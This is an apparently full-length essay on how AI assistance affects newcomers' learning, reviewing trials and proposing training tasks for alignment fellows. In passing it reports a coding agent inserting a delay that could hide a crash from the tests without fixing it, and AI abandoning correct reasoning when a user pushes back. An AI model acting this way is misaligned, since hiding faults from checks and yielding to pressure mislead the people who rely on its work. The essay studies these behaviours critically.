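People who worry about the loss of starter tasks assume that newcomers learn less when an agent does the work. Researchers have tested something close to this in randomised trials with programmers, school pupils, students and lawyers. In a typical trial, researchers let a random group use AI for a task, then test everyone without it.

### Programmers learning a new library

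In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report the trial that most resembles a newcomer's first weeks on a project. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who wrote Python every week but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that juggle several operations at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features using Trio. One group had an AI assistant in a sidebar that could see their code and write the correct solution on request. The other group coded by hand. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, mostly on finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts.

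The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who coded by hand averaged 67%. According to Anthropic's account of the trial, the gap was widest on debugging questions. Debugging is also the skill that Anthropic's own staff feared losing. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The group without AI ran into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that fixing those errors taught them debugging.

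Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
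| Let the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the assistant find and fix the errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the engineers who had no AI. Even the best ways of using the assistant seem to have preserved learning without adding to it. The people who kept asking the assistant to fix their errors were the slowest and scored worst on the quiz. Many newcomers would now debug a training run the same way. But the groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the engineers who asked conceptual questions may have been better to begin with.

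The size of the overall gap is also uncertain. The measured gap was 0.74 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). If the 52 engineers were split evenly, only a gap above about 0.56 SD would have been statistically significant. A true effect of 0.3 SD would have either missed significance or appeared nearly twice its real size or more.

### Practice scores and test scores

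Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger trial in school mathematics, with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey, and reported it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The trial covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each session, students first practised on problems with their notes and textbook. Some also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and others had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. Then all the students took an exam without AI.

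Students with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse in the exam. Students with GPT Tutor did 127% better in practice, and their exam results were statistically indistinguishable from the control group's. Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base, the unrestricted version, as a crutch. Judging by practice scores alone would have overstated how much students learned with either tool.

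A senior researcher who looks only at a newcomer's output could make the same mistake, since a finished reproduction looks the same whether or not the newcomer understands it.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar drop after a session of about 15 minutes. They gave 354 American adults a series of fraction problems. One group could get answers from GPT-5 on the first 12, then lost access without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used AI solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

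Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in this first experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the early problems, and people with AI could pass that bar without knowing any fractions. In a second experiment, with 667 people, they based exclusions on an unaided pretest instead. People who had used AI still did worse without it, but the gap shrank from 0.45 SD to 0.20 SD (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

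In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The 12% who reported not using the assistant solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%. Since they didn't use the assistant, they probably scored higher because they were more able or more determined from the start. The same could be true of the engineers who learned the most in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

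### When access to AI improved learning

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College. Students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the control group scored 56.3%, and students who had been allowed to use AI for the essay scored 7.2 percentage points higher, a gain of 0.28 SD. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that gap narrowly missed statistical significance. Cheating on the test may explain some of the immediate gain, which fell to 0.15 SD when Contractor and Reyes left out students who admitted breaking the rules.

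The experiment fixed the time for the assignment, so students with AI spent no less time on it, but they wrote a little less and read more. Where people can leave early, AI may also reduce learning by shortening the time they spend on a task. A newcomer who uses AI to finish a reproduction in a day instead of a week may learn less for this reason, unless they spend the other four days understanding it.

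Fixed time cannot fully explain why this result differs from Shen and Tamkin's, because their engineers also had 35 minutes and used nearly as much of it with AI as without. The tests also measured different things, which may matter more. The undergraduates had to recall and explain facts, and they used ChatGPT mostly to explain concepts. The engineers were tested on understanding code, but with the assistant they avoided many of the errors that they would have learned from about how Trio works. If that is the reason, letting AI debug training code puts learning at greater risk than letting it read the literature.

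Law students also did better than researchers had predicted in a trial at the University of Minnesota. One group used AI to summarise legal sources, then applied those sources to a client's problem without it, and beat students who had never used AI. In National Law Review's *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?*, the researchers say they think the benefit was indirect, because a better summary gave the students a better starting point. That is useful to a lawyer, but it doesn't mean the students had become better at reasoning. When all the students later used AI to revise their memos, the weak memos improved, but many of the strong ones got worse.

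The most encouraging workplace evidence comes from *Generative AI at work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, who studied a company as it gradually gave customer-support staff an AI assistant. Among the 5,179 workers studied, the newer and less skilled gained most and the most experienced gained little, according to the review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). The assistant suggested replies based on data from highly productive workers, so it seems to have passed some of their know-how on to beginners.

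Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond also looked at software outages, when the AI assistant made no suggestions. Agents who had worked with it for some time still handled chats faster than before they had it, which suggests they had learned something. The outages were not a randomized experiment, and speed is only one part of the skill. Contractor and Reyes describe the results as consistent with learning, which seems about right. Support agents also hold the conversation themselves, decide whether to use each suggestion, and see within minutes how the customer reacts. A newcomer who delegates a whole experiment to an AI gets much less of that practice.

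### Juniors and seniors using the same tool

Patent lawyers are a better match for researchers, since their work takes years to master and depends on judgment. Autor, an economist at MIT, and six Google researchers followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* reports that lawyers with an AI drafting tool wrote drafts that were 0.34 SD better after 10 days and 0.38 SD better after 90. At the end, everyone reviewed a patent application without AI, and the lawyers who had used the tool did 0.32 SD better, according to the newsletter The Signal.

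Almost all of that benefit went to experienced lawyers, with those who had at least seven years' experience gaining 0.45 SD. Juniors did about the same on average with AI as without it, but more of them did well and more did poorly, so some seem to have done worse than they would have without it. Autor and his colleagues suggest that people may need a foundation of expertise before AI's help turns into lasting skill. If so, newcomers to alignment research may benefit less because they are still building that foundation.

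Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the full protocol, Google paid for the study, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed. The registered plan, Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, also included training in how to use the tool, so the result may not hold for juniors who get the tool without training.

### Coding agents, and results that did not repeat

Most of these trials used chat assistants, while alignment researchers now use agents that write and run the code. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent. In the study, 54 computer science students built a small web game using either an agent that edited their files or a chatbot limited to generic snippets of at most five lines, so that students with the chatbot had to write the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own code and extended it without the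 agent.

Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they understood their code much less, by more than 0.8 SD. Weaker programmers submitted code as accurate as stronger ones did, so the code no longer showed which students knew more. Students who pasted in the instructions or accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand least. The agent group did slightly better on the extension task, but only because they started from better code. Among students whose first version was equally good, those who had used the agent did worse on it. Most still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

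That experiment compared two AI tools, so it doesn't show how either compares with working alone. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with 55 programming students, included a group without AI. Students with AI wrote better code but scored 41% on a quiz about its content, against 53% for the others. Straight after the session, 85% of those without AI could accurately recall a line they had submitted, compared with 48% of those with it. The gap in quiz scores was the same 48 hours later. Remembering a line of code matters little in itself, but a researcher who has forgotten what a script does will find it harder to explain a strange result.

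Tools that make learners do more of the work do not always help. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered people towards learning from the same AI tool, for example with hints or written guidance. The steering raised later test scores in four experiments and made no detectable difference in the other two. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared three ways of teaching 54 people to code. People who used a hands-on workbench that withheld full solutions learned more than those who used an ordinary chatbot or an AI teacher that also withheld full solutions, but each group had fewer than 20 people. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (2026) tested one teaching aid at two universities. The aid improved beginners' immediate results at TU Delft, mainly on one topic, but had no overall effect at the second university.

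Across 14 other studies, Contractor and Reyes calculate an average learning gain from AI of 0.19 SD. That average combines specially built tutors with ordinary chatbots, and teaching experiments with small samples often find effects that do not hold up. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites a review of 56 studies, only 21% of which had enough participants to meet minimum standards. Fan also notes that researchers have randomised which tool people get, but not how much of the thinking people do themselves. Most of the results fit the idea that delegating the thinking is what harms learning, but it remains unproven.

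Few experiments last long enough to show whether the differences accumulate. In one that Fan cites, 120 people studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or in the traditional way, then took a surprise test 45 days later. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. Fan also describes records of 3.2 million interactions on an adaptive-learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems AI could solve, and their scores rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised ones. This is what one would expect if students were having AI do their practice, though other things also changed in those years.

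### Doing a task with AI and never being given it

In all these trials, people with AI were still given the task. When a senior researcher gives a starter task to an agent, the newcomer may never see it. Lichtinger, who studied AI-adopting firms with Hosseini, argues in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that experiments giving juniors and seniors the same task don't capture how juniors' usual tasks are more likely to go to AI.

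In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, students without AI answered 30.6% of the questions correctly before studying and 56.3% after 35 minutes. Studying therefore added about 26 points, and access to AI added another 7. The two tests used different questions, so the ratio between these gains is only approximate. Even the students who learned least efficiently probably knew more about gene editing than if somebody else had written the essay. Shen and Tamkin's trial had no group that took the quiz without first doing the task, so we can't tell how much the four engineers who let the assistant write everything learned, and it may have been very little.

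A newcomer who loses a task also loses the feedback on it. *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer* (Cline, 2026) describes how junior lawyers learn by drafting a memo, getting extensive corrections from a senior, and revising it. Cline argues that they learn from constructing the memo, not from reading a finished one. If an agent drafts the memo, the senior may correct the agent, and the junior may never hear the corrections. None of the trials above measures the loss of a mentor's feedback, and Anthropic lists the difference between AI help and human help as an open question.

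How much a newcomer loses also depends on what they do with the freed time. If an agent reproduces the deception probe in an afternoon and the newcomer spends the week testing it on new kinds of lies, they may learn more than they would have from the reproduction. If they spend the week reading the agent's reports, they are probably in a similar position to the engineers who scored 39%.

### A trial with alignment fellows

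No published experiment tests any of this on alignment researchers. The tests in existing experiments also have known answers, and most were given within a few days of the task, whereas research taste develops over months and is hard to grade. A fellowship programme would be a good place to run such an experiment, because it brings in a group of newcomers at once and can assign their tasks. Goedecke writes in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that Shen and Tamkin's paper came from the Anthropic Fellows programme.

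Such a trial needs three groups. Each mentor's project would include a starter task, such as reproducing a probe on a new model. The trial would randomly assign each fellow to do the task by hand, do it with an agent, or receive the agent's finished reproduction and spend the time on the rest of the project. Mentors would spend the same number of hours with each fellow, so that differences in mentoring time could not explain the result.

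Later, every fellow would work without AI on a finished experiment with deliberate faults, such as a swapped label, a missing baseline, or examples labeled "deceptive" in which the model told the truth. They would decide whether to trust the result and what to check next. Graders who did not know which group a fellow was in would score the answers, and fellows would repeat the test with new faults after three months, about as long as the patent lawyers' trial. To test research taste, fellows could rank proposed experiments that senior researchers had already run but not published, and the graders could compare the rankings with the actual results. Asking fellows how much they had learned would not be enough. Middlebury students who worked without AI thought it would have raised their test scores by about 25 points, more than six times the actual effect.

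The main obstacle is the number of people. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about

n = 16 / d²

people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. An effect as large as Shen and Tamkin's needs about 29 people per group, but an effect of 0.3 SD needs about 178, or more than 500 fellows across three groups. That is far more than a programme could easily recruit at once.

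A smaller study could have each fellow do several starter tasks, some by hand and some with an agent, and then test what they learned from each. Comparing fellows with themselves removes much of the difference in ability between people. If scores under the two conditions had a correlation of 0.5, about 90 fellows could detect an effect of 0.3 SD, compared with about 360 fellows split into two groups. But general lessons, such as suspecting the labels first, would carry over from one task to the next and make the difference look smaller than it is. This design also could not show the effect on research taste, which a fellow builds up from all the tasks together. To measure that, programmes would have to assign people to groups for the whole fellowship and pool results over several years.

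The comparison between the first and third groups matters most for a senior researcher deciding which tasks to hand out. If fellows who received the finished reproduction were just as good at spotting the faults, she could keep giving such tasks to agents without worrying that fellows were missing out. If they were much worse, the programme would know roughly how much an hour of her supervision helped fellows, and could decide whether it was worth providing.

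## Training tasks designed to replace the lost ones

Mentors in a fellowship programme that starts next month cannot wait years for trial results before deciding how fellows will get the practice that starter tasks used to provide. Osmani (2026), a software engineer, writes in *Earning taste and judgment* that almost all of his judgment came from thousands of routine repetitions. Agents now do that routine work, so he thinks juniors have to develop judgment deliberately.

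A mentor sets a training task mainly for what the learner gains, whether or not anyone needs the result. In the earlier rule for handing out a task, S (the time the senior researcher would need without the junior) is zero for a pure training task, because she would never have done it herself. She should set one only if the learning is worth more to her than the hours she spends instructing and checking. Most current proposals would either increase the learning from each of those hours or have someone else pay for them.

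### What makes a good training task

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mentors MATS fellows, includes a good example in his guide for newcomers. The newcomer has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them through a small model such as GPT-2 Small, and records the activations at a middle layer. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector:

v = mean(h for happy prompts) − mean(h for sad prompts)

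The newcomer then adds a multiple of this vector to the activations while the small model writes,

h′ = h + αv

and asks another model to rate how happy the text is. The rating should go up.

Nobody needs this vector, but the exercise teaches well. The mentor knows roughly what should happen, so she can quickly see whether the result is plausible and spend the meeting on the reasons. The exercise also takes little compute, so a mistake wastes only minutes. When it fails, the newcomer learns about problems that will come up again in real projects. If the rating doesn't change, the newcomer may have tried only one value of α, and Nanda warns that the model's behaviour varies a lot with α. Another likely cause is that the average includes the first token of each prompt, which should be left out because its activations are often abnormally large.

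A good training task also lets the mentor see how the newcomer reached the result. An agent could produce a correct steering vector from a single request, so the mentor learns little from the finished vector unless she also sees the newcomer's notes, failed attempts and conversations with AI.

### Small projects of growing length

Nanda's guide, last updated in September 2025, uses tasks like this as a route into mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour). Newcomers spend at most a month, about 200 working hours, on the basics, which include coding a small language model from scratch and learning a few standard techniques, such as linear probes. Nanda thinks that people who read papers for months before running any experiments lack the context that would make the reading useful.

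The newcomer then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, finishing between two and 20 of them. Nanda recommends changing approach after two hours without learning anything, and spending at least an hour after each project reviewing what went wrong and what to do differently. The projects then grow into sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint, the newcomer drops the project unless it looks truly promising, which gives them practice in a decision that a senior researcher used to make for them.

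The order in which newcomers learn skills depends on how quickly they get feedback on each one. Running and interpreting an experiment comes early because the newcomer finds out within hours whether it worked. Choosing projects comes late, and Nanda advises newcomers to borrow an idea from a mentor or extend an existing paper until then. To build research taste, he suggests exercises that give faster feedback than a finished project, such as regularly restating a mentor's advice and asking the mentor to correct any mistakes.

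All of this takes little of a mentor's time. Nanda writes that when he began supervising, he was surprised how much difference a weekly check-in made. He also reports that people new to interpretability have often published a paper at a top conference within a few months of joining him. But they had passed a selective application process and had him as a mentor, so their success is weak evidence of how well the route works for a weaker applicant or someone working alone.

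### Attempting the work first, then comparing

Some proposals let trainees use an agent, but only late in the task. Mitchell Hashimoto, the developer behind the terminal program Ghostty, did this when he was learning to use coding agents. He wrote each change by hand, then tried to get an agent to produce something equally good without showing it his version (*My AI Adoption Journey*, 2026). He calls the process "excruciating" because it got in the way of finishing anything. But he learned to break work into small, clear tasks, separate planning from execution, and give the agent a way to check its own output. He also learned which tasks not to give it.

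Hashimoto was already an expert and was studying the agent, but a newcomer who does the same thing is also learning the work and needs someone to say which of the two versions is better. Hashimoto is deeply worried about juniors who lack the fundamentals.

Some companies have adapted the idea for beginners. McKinsey Quarterly's *Building expertise in the age of AI* calls it the answer-key model, in which the employee attempts a task, AI grades the attempt, and a manager discusses the differences with the employee. At one real-estate firm, an AI agent wrote more thorough market assessments than juniors did. The firm still had juniors write their own, by walking the neighbourhoods and studying the traffic, and then compare them with the agent's. In McKinsey's newsletter on the same idea, *Corporate-approved cheat sheet* (2026), the exercise allows for mistakes in the AI's version too.

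The best evidence for designed training tasks comes from medicine. According to McKinsey Quarterly, giving physicians a language model barely improved their diagnoses in the long term, but physicians who had to reconcile their own reasoning with the model's later did as well as the model alone. In another experiment, first-year medical students spent five days answering AI-written case questions with automated feedback. They then outperformed second-year students on the diagnoses they had practised, both immediately and two weeks later. The second-years had not had that practice, so the result shows that a short course of artificial cases can teach specific diagnoses, not that it matches a year's progress in medicine. McKinsey also warns that comparing and reconciling takes effort and can overwhelm beginners.

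An agent's research often can't be checked against a known answer the way a diagnosis can. McKinsey Quarterly suggests tracking the gap between the employee's attempt and the AI's output, and taking a narrowing gap as evidence of growing judgment. That measure could mislead in alignment research, because the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up reasonable hypotheses too early, and a fellow who came to resemble them would be getting worse. The comparison needs a mentor who can tell when the fellow was right and the agent wrong.

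In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University propose that early-career researchers should do the skill-building parts of research without AI until they can perform and judge them independently. Those parts include choosing questions, reading the core literature, carrying out methods, diagnosing errors, interpreting results and working out an argument. A senior colleague decides when the newcomer is competent, with no fixed number of repetitions, and AI can then take on more.

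They think a society that could no longer explain or contest its own science would have lost the ability to correct it, even if AI did every scientific task better than people. The skills therefore have to pass to each new generation. Someone who thinks science exists only to produce correct results would not accept this premise, but an alignment researcher has a more practical reason to accept it, because the systems the field is trying to check are the same kind of system that would be doing the checking.

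Heidari and Mohseni admit that nobody can see whether a researcher formed an opinion before asking an AI. They recommend strict rules only where a supervisor can observe the process, as in courses and supervised training. In other settings, they suggest testing the skill directly by having students analyse data live in an examination or criticise work they have not seen before. They do not test the framework they propose. The evidence they cite for unaided practice includes Shen and Tamkin's trial.

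### Teaching inside real projects

The other proposals keep newcomers on real work and change who supervises them. MATS Research reports that the hiring organisations it interviewed wanted fellows to have practice with large codebases, which short solo projects rarely provide. They suggested that programmes give fellows access to shared computing clusters and a large model codebase, where fellows would submit pull requests (proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they enter the shared code).

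Having fellows submit changes to existing code for review would restore the feedback that newcomers lose when a senior corrects an agent's draft instead of theirs. It would also teach them to work with code they did not write, which is a large part of working with agents. But each change needs a reviewer, and a fellow who submits an agent's code without understanding it would learn little from the comments.

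Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman, two senior engineers at Microsoft, want companies to make teaching juniors an official part of the job. InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer Pipeline* (2026) describes their article, *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, as a peer-reviewed opinion piece. They propose that trained senior engineers, called preceptors, each take on three to five juniors in a real product team for at least a year. The company would accept that juniors reduce the team's output at first and treat the juniors' growth as an explicit goal.

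Juniors and preceptors would use agents together, so that the preceptor can explain aloud why she rejects a suggestion. In one of the article's examples, a program crashed because two of its parts sometimes ran in the wrong order, and the agent responded by inserting a short delay. The delay could hide the fault from the tests without removing it. A junior might well accept it, while an engineer who knew the program would see that the next change in timing could bring the crash back. Russinovich and Hanselman would also have coding assistants question juniors before giving them code, and would let preceptors read juniors' chat logs. Reading the logs is probably the easiest part of the proposal for a research mentor to copy, because it takes minutes, and it shows which questions the newcomer never asked.

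In Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model*, Molly Kinder proposes training junior lawyers and consultants the way hospitals train residents. Residents examine patients and propose treatments from the start, and senior doctors discuss each case with them and gradually grant more independence. Under her proposal, learning would be the purpose of the job, and junior lawyers would watch negotiations and then lead cases. The equivalent in alignment research would probably be a newcomer who sits in when the team chooses its next experiment, then proposes experiments, and eventually runs a project.

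Kinder says that this is expensive. American taxpayers help pay for medical residencies through Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and she suggests that firms that automate entry-level jobs pay into a fund for training in other professions. According to Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, she now favours requiring companies that cut young workers to pay for white-collar apprenticeships. Alignment fellowships already have outside funders, so their problem is finding enough mentor time. Kinder also suggests that foundations pay for standard curricula and for organisations that help employers run the training, which could save mentors from inventing each task themselves.

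Samsonau and Pearce (2026), in *The Research Guide*, propose a separate profession to do some of this teaching. Their proposal is for school pupils, undergraduates and adults outside universities, whose research programmes usually copy the doctorate, with one mentor and a few students. They argue that a guide trained to make an expert's unspoken decisions visible need not be an elite researcher. Nobody has shown that this holds for fellowships, where the hardest part may be recognising that a number like 0.148 is strange. A trained guide could still run the early exercises and leave the senior researcher to discuss the results.

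The proposals differ widely in how much they ask of a mentor, and hardly any of them has had a direct test.

| Proposal | Mentor's time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short projects of growing length (Nanda) | About one meeting a week | His experience with selected fellows |
| Attempt, then compare with AI (McKinsey Quarterly) | A discussion after each attempt | Experiments in medicine |
| No AI for core skills until competent (Heidari and Mohseni) | Supervision throughout, plus judging competence | Learning experiments, but no trial of the rule |
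| Shared codebase (MATS Research) | Review of every submitted change | Employers' opinions |
| Preceptors (Russinovich and Hanselman) | One senior for three to five juniors, for a year or more | No results reported |
| Residencies (Brookings) | Close supervision that fades over years | Long use in medicine, none reported in office work |

### A four-week plan

A mentor could combine several of these ideas in a month. The plan below is an untested illustration, and its hours are invented. It uses the lie-detecting probe again, on a model small enough that each run takes minutes.

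| Week | What the fellow does | Fellow's hours | Mentor's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reproduces a published probe on a new model, without AI | 35 | 3 |
| 2 | Predicts the results of ten variations, then runs them | 30 | 2 |
| 3 | Compares the work with an agent's version | 25 | 2 |
| 4 | Reviews two analyses by an agent, one with a planted error | 20 | 3 |
| Total | | 110 | 10 |

Before the month starts, the mentor spends about six more hours preparing. She has an agent run the reproduction and the variations, checks the results so she knows roughly what should happen, and plants the error.

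In week 1, the fellow can use documentation and the original paper but no AI, and logs each choice and each bug. If stuck for four hours, they write down what they have tried and ask for help. The mentor pays more attention to the log than to the final score. She looks at the order in which the fellow searched for problems, especially whether they opened the data file before trying one layer after another, and at which choices they noticed making. A fellow who took the activations from the last token because the example code did, without questioning it, has a gap to discuss even if the probe works.

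**Week 2.** Each variation changes one thing, such as the layer, the wording of the prompts or the kind of lie. One variation replaces the probe with a classifier that sees only the text. Before each run, the fellow writes down a range that they are 80% sure will contain the AUROC and explains why in a sentence. A well-calibrated person should get about eight of the ten results in range, and would get four or fewer less than 1% of the time if the results were independent. They are not quite independent, because one misunderstanding about the probe can spoil several predictions. The purpose of the exercise is to find such misunderstandings.

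The mentor pays most attention to the reasons behind a fellow's predictions. If a fellow wrongly expects the choice of layer to matter most, the results will correct that. A fellow who predicts a range of 0.5 to 1 every time will often be right, but the range is too wide to be useful.

**Week 3.** An agent gets the same instructions the fellow had in week 1 and, as in Hashimoto's practice, cannot see the fellow's code. The fellow lists every difference between the two versions, decides which choice is better, and runs experiments to settle the differences that matter. The mentor checks whether the fellow defended all their own choices or deferred to the agent whenever its score was higher, since a higher score can come from an easier test set. At the end, the fellow says which parts of the project they would now give to an agent and how they would check its work.

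In week 4, the fellow gets two short reports by an agent on related questions and decides whether the team should rely on each. One contains a planted error that produces no error message. For example, it could count some correct answers as lies, as one of Kumar's datasets did. The other has no planted error, so the fellow can't score well by rejecting both. The mentor needs to have read this second report carefully, because the agent may have made an error of its own.

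The mentor counts a fellow's false alarms as well as the correct catch. The University of Texas and the accounting firm KPMG studied more than 523 of the firm's early-career staff as they worked with AI agents. *Shaping Early-Career Success in the Age of AI*, from the McCombs School of Business, explains that the researchers first recorded what the agents produced alone so they could see whether a person added anything. HR Dive reports that weaker reviewers did not improve on the agent's work and often chased irrelevant issues or steered the agent the wrong way. A fellow who objects to a report's axis labels but misses its false claims makes the same mistake.

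For one fellow, the plan takes 16 hours of the mentor's time, including preparation. If four fellows did it together and discussed weeks 2 and 4 as a group, the mentor's total would be 31 hours, or just under eight per fellow. A later cohort could reuse most of the material, though the planted error would need replacing once people had talked about it. The fellow's 110 hours are harder to reduce. They take up more than a quarter of the working time in a ten-week fellowship and don't produce a paper.

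### When to let AI write the code

BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, gives newcomers nearly the opposite advice. Its *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* recommends having AI write all the code in a 30-hour research sprint. BlueDot argues that a sprint should train research taste, which develops only through many rounds of choosing an experiment and being surprised by the result. Less coding also leaves more time for writing up the project, which brings feedback and the next opportunity, and using AI to code is itself a skill alignment researchers need.

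Some invented numbers illustrate this argument. Suppose each experiment takes two hours to design and interpret, plus eight hours to code by hand or one hour with an agent. In 30 hours, a newcomer who codes by hand finishes three experiments, and one who uses an agent finishes ten. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) makes a similar argument about the whole field. He thinks the bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter, and that funders should stop paying for the capacity to run experiments.

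But ten experiments train someone's taste better than three only if most of the results are sound. A newcomer who believes a broken experiment learns something false about which ideas work. BlueDot recognises this problem and suggests asking the same model to summarise the code, then questioning it until you are confident that the code does what you intended. This is a weak check for a newcomer. When Russinovich and Hanselman challenged the agent about its delay, it admitted that its reasoning was flawed, but they warn that AI will also abandon correct reasoning when a user suggests it is wrong. A newcomer who doesn't know the answer can't tell by asking more questions whether the model is admitting a real mistake or abandoning a correct answer.

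Instead of reading every line, a newcomer can check an agent's code better by running it on data where the right answer is known, predicting the result in advance, and reading a sample of the examples. Someone who does these things by habit loses little by letting an agent write the code. Others may finish ten experiments without noticing that the labels were wrong in all of them.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. BlueDot says that "there is a time and a place" for writing and understanding every line, but not in a 30-hour sprint. Heidari and Mohseni are thinking of training that takes years, and expect people to use more AI as they become competent. Nanda falls between them. He thinks that anyone who doesn't use language models heavily for research code is making a mistake, and attributes a good part of his fellows' improvement over six months to better models. But he wants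 newcomers to understand the core techniques well enough to explain them correctly and code them on a simple model, with AI's help if necessary.

BlueDot's advice suits someone with a few days who wants to find out whether they like research or to practice choosing questions. It also suits a fellow who has already built a similar experiment by hand. Unaided work is better for someone who has several weeks, can't yet tell a broken experiment from a failed idea, and has a mentor to turn to when stuck. A mentor who is unsure which applies could start with the review from week 4. If the fellow finds the error and explains how, the first three weeks of the plan would probably waste their time.

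Newcomers also have a reason to prefer BlueDot's advice even when it is wrong for them. They compete for jobs on what they have produced, and BlueDot is probably right that nobody will be impressed by how much of the code a person wrote. A month of unaided practice puts a fellow behind others who spent it producing results. The organisations that MATS Research interviewed proposed that each fellow leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would reduce the disadvantage, because a mentor who had watched a fellow find a planted error could cite it as concrete evidence.

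### Tasks that nobody is waiting for

Practice with a known answer leaves out part of research. Samsonau and Pearce make this point about school laboratories, where the question, method and expected result are fixed in advance and the pupil compares a measured number with the expected one. Such exercises leave out research judgment because a teacher cannot grade it against an answer key. The first half of the four-week plan has some of this weakness. Week 4 also differs from a real project, because the fellow knows there may be something to find, whereas normally nobody tells a researcher that a dataset is faulty.

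Training tasks also have lower stakes than real work. Customers were going to wear the clothes that Lave and Wenger's apprentice tailors hemmed. A fellow who knows that nobody will use the reproduction may stop at the first plausible number, and the mentor may read it less carefully than a result she was about to publish. Companies that use simulations are betting that these losses are tolerable. McKinsey Quarterly quotes Josh Bronstein, Bank of America's head of talent, as wanting to give people simulated experiences quickly, so that they develop judgment they would otherwise have gained from tasks that AI can do now or soon will. The bank's bet is more reasonable for skills that have right answers, like the medical students' diagnoses, than for research taste.

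A task can be open even if nobody depends on the result. In the International Young Physicists' Tournament, which Samsonau and Pearce describe, school teams spend nearly a year on 17 physics questions without predetermined answers, then defend their solutions against other teams. A fellowship could give several fellows the same open question and have them criticise each other's answers, which would restore some of the pressure without taking much of a mentor's time.

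Continuing to give juniors some real starter tasks may also take less senior time, even if using an agent would be faster. In the earlier invented example, involving a junior in a reproduction took the senior three hours longer than using an agent. The 16 hours that one fellow's four-week plan takes would cover that extra time for five such tasks, each of which somebody needs done. Even the group version takes more time than two such tasks would add. The plan shows the mentor more clearly what the fellow can and cannot do, but a programme with time for only one of the two should probably choose the real tasks.

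Some real tasks may even be worth a senior researcher's time for their output. If a team's next paper depends on a result that an agent produced, the senior has a reason to have a newcomer rebuild the experiment without seeing the agent's code, since the same agent may repeat its mistake when checking the result. Heidari and Mohseni recommend reproducing published work by hand as training. When the result is unpublished, the newcomer does the same exercise for a team that wants to know the answer. Some disagreements between the two results will come from the newcomer's own bugs, and the senior will have to investigate those too, so she would do this only for the few results that matter most.

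## How fewer trained juniors would affect the supply of mentors

Most training tasks depend on a senior researcher with time to look at the result, and alignment research was already short of such people before agents could run experiments. In interviews in late 2025, MATS Research heard that a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the mentoring gets worse, even if there is money to hire more. A team that grows too fast can overwhelm its senior staff.

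Organisations respond to a shortage of mentors by hiring people who need almost no supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own agenda. Because they can't risk a bad hire, they rely mostly on having worked with the candidate or on the word of a colleague they trust. Juniors without such connections struggle to get the jobs where they would learn enough to supervise others, so the shortage tends to prolong itself. However, some larger organisations could have supervised more people but couldn't hire them because of internal limits on headcount.

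Fellowships could break this cycle, but they are selective too. MATS reports that about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in its summer 2026 cohort. For applicants in empirical research, half of the score came from research skills and 35% from technical execution. MATS multiplied the research part by 0.6 if their experience was in a distant field. This scoring favours people who have already done some research, and starter tasks used to provide that experience.

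### Why mentors are scarce

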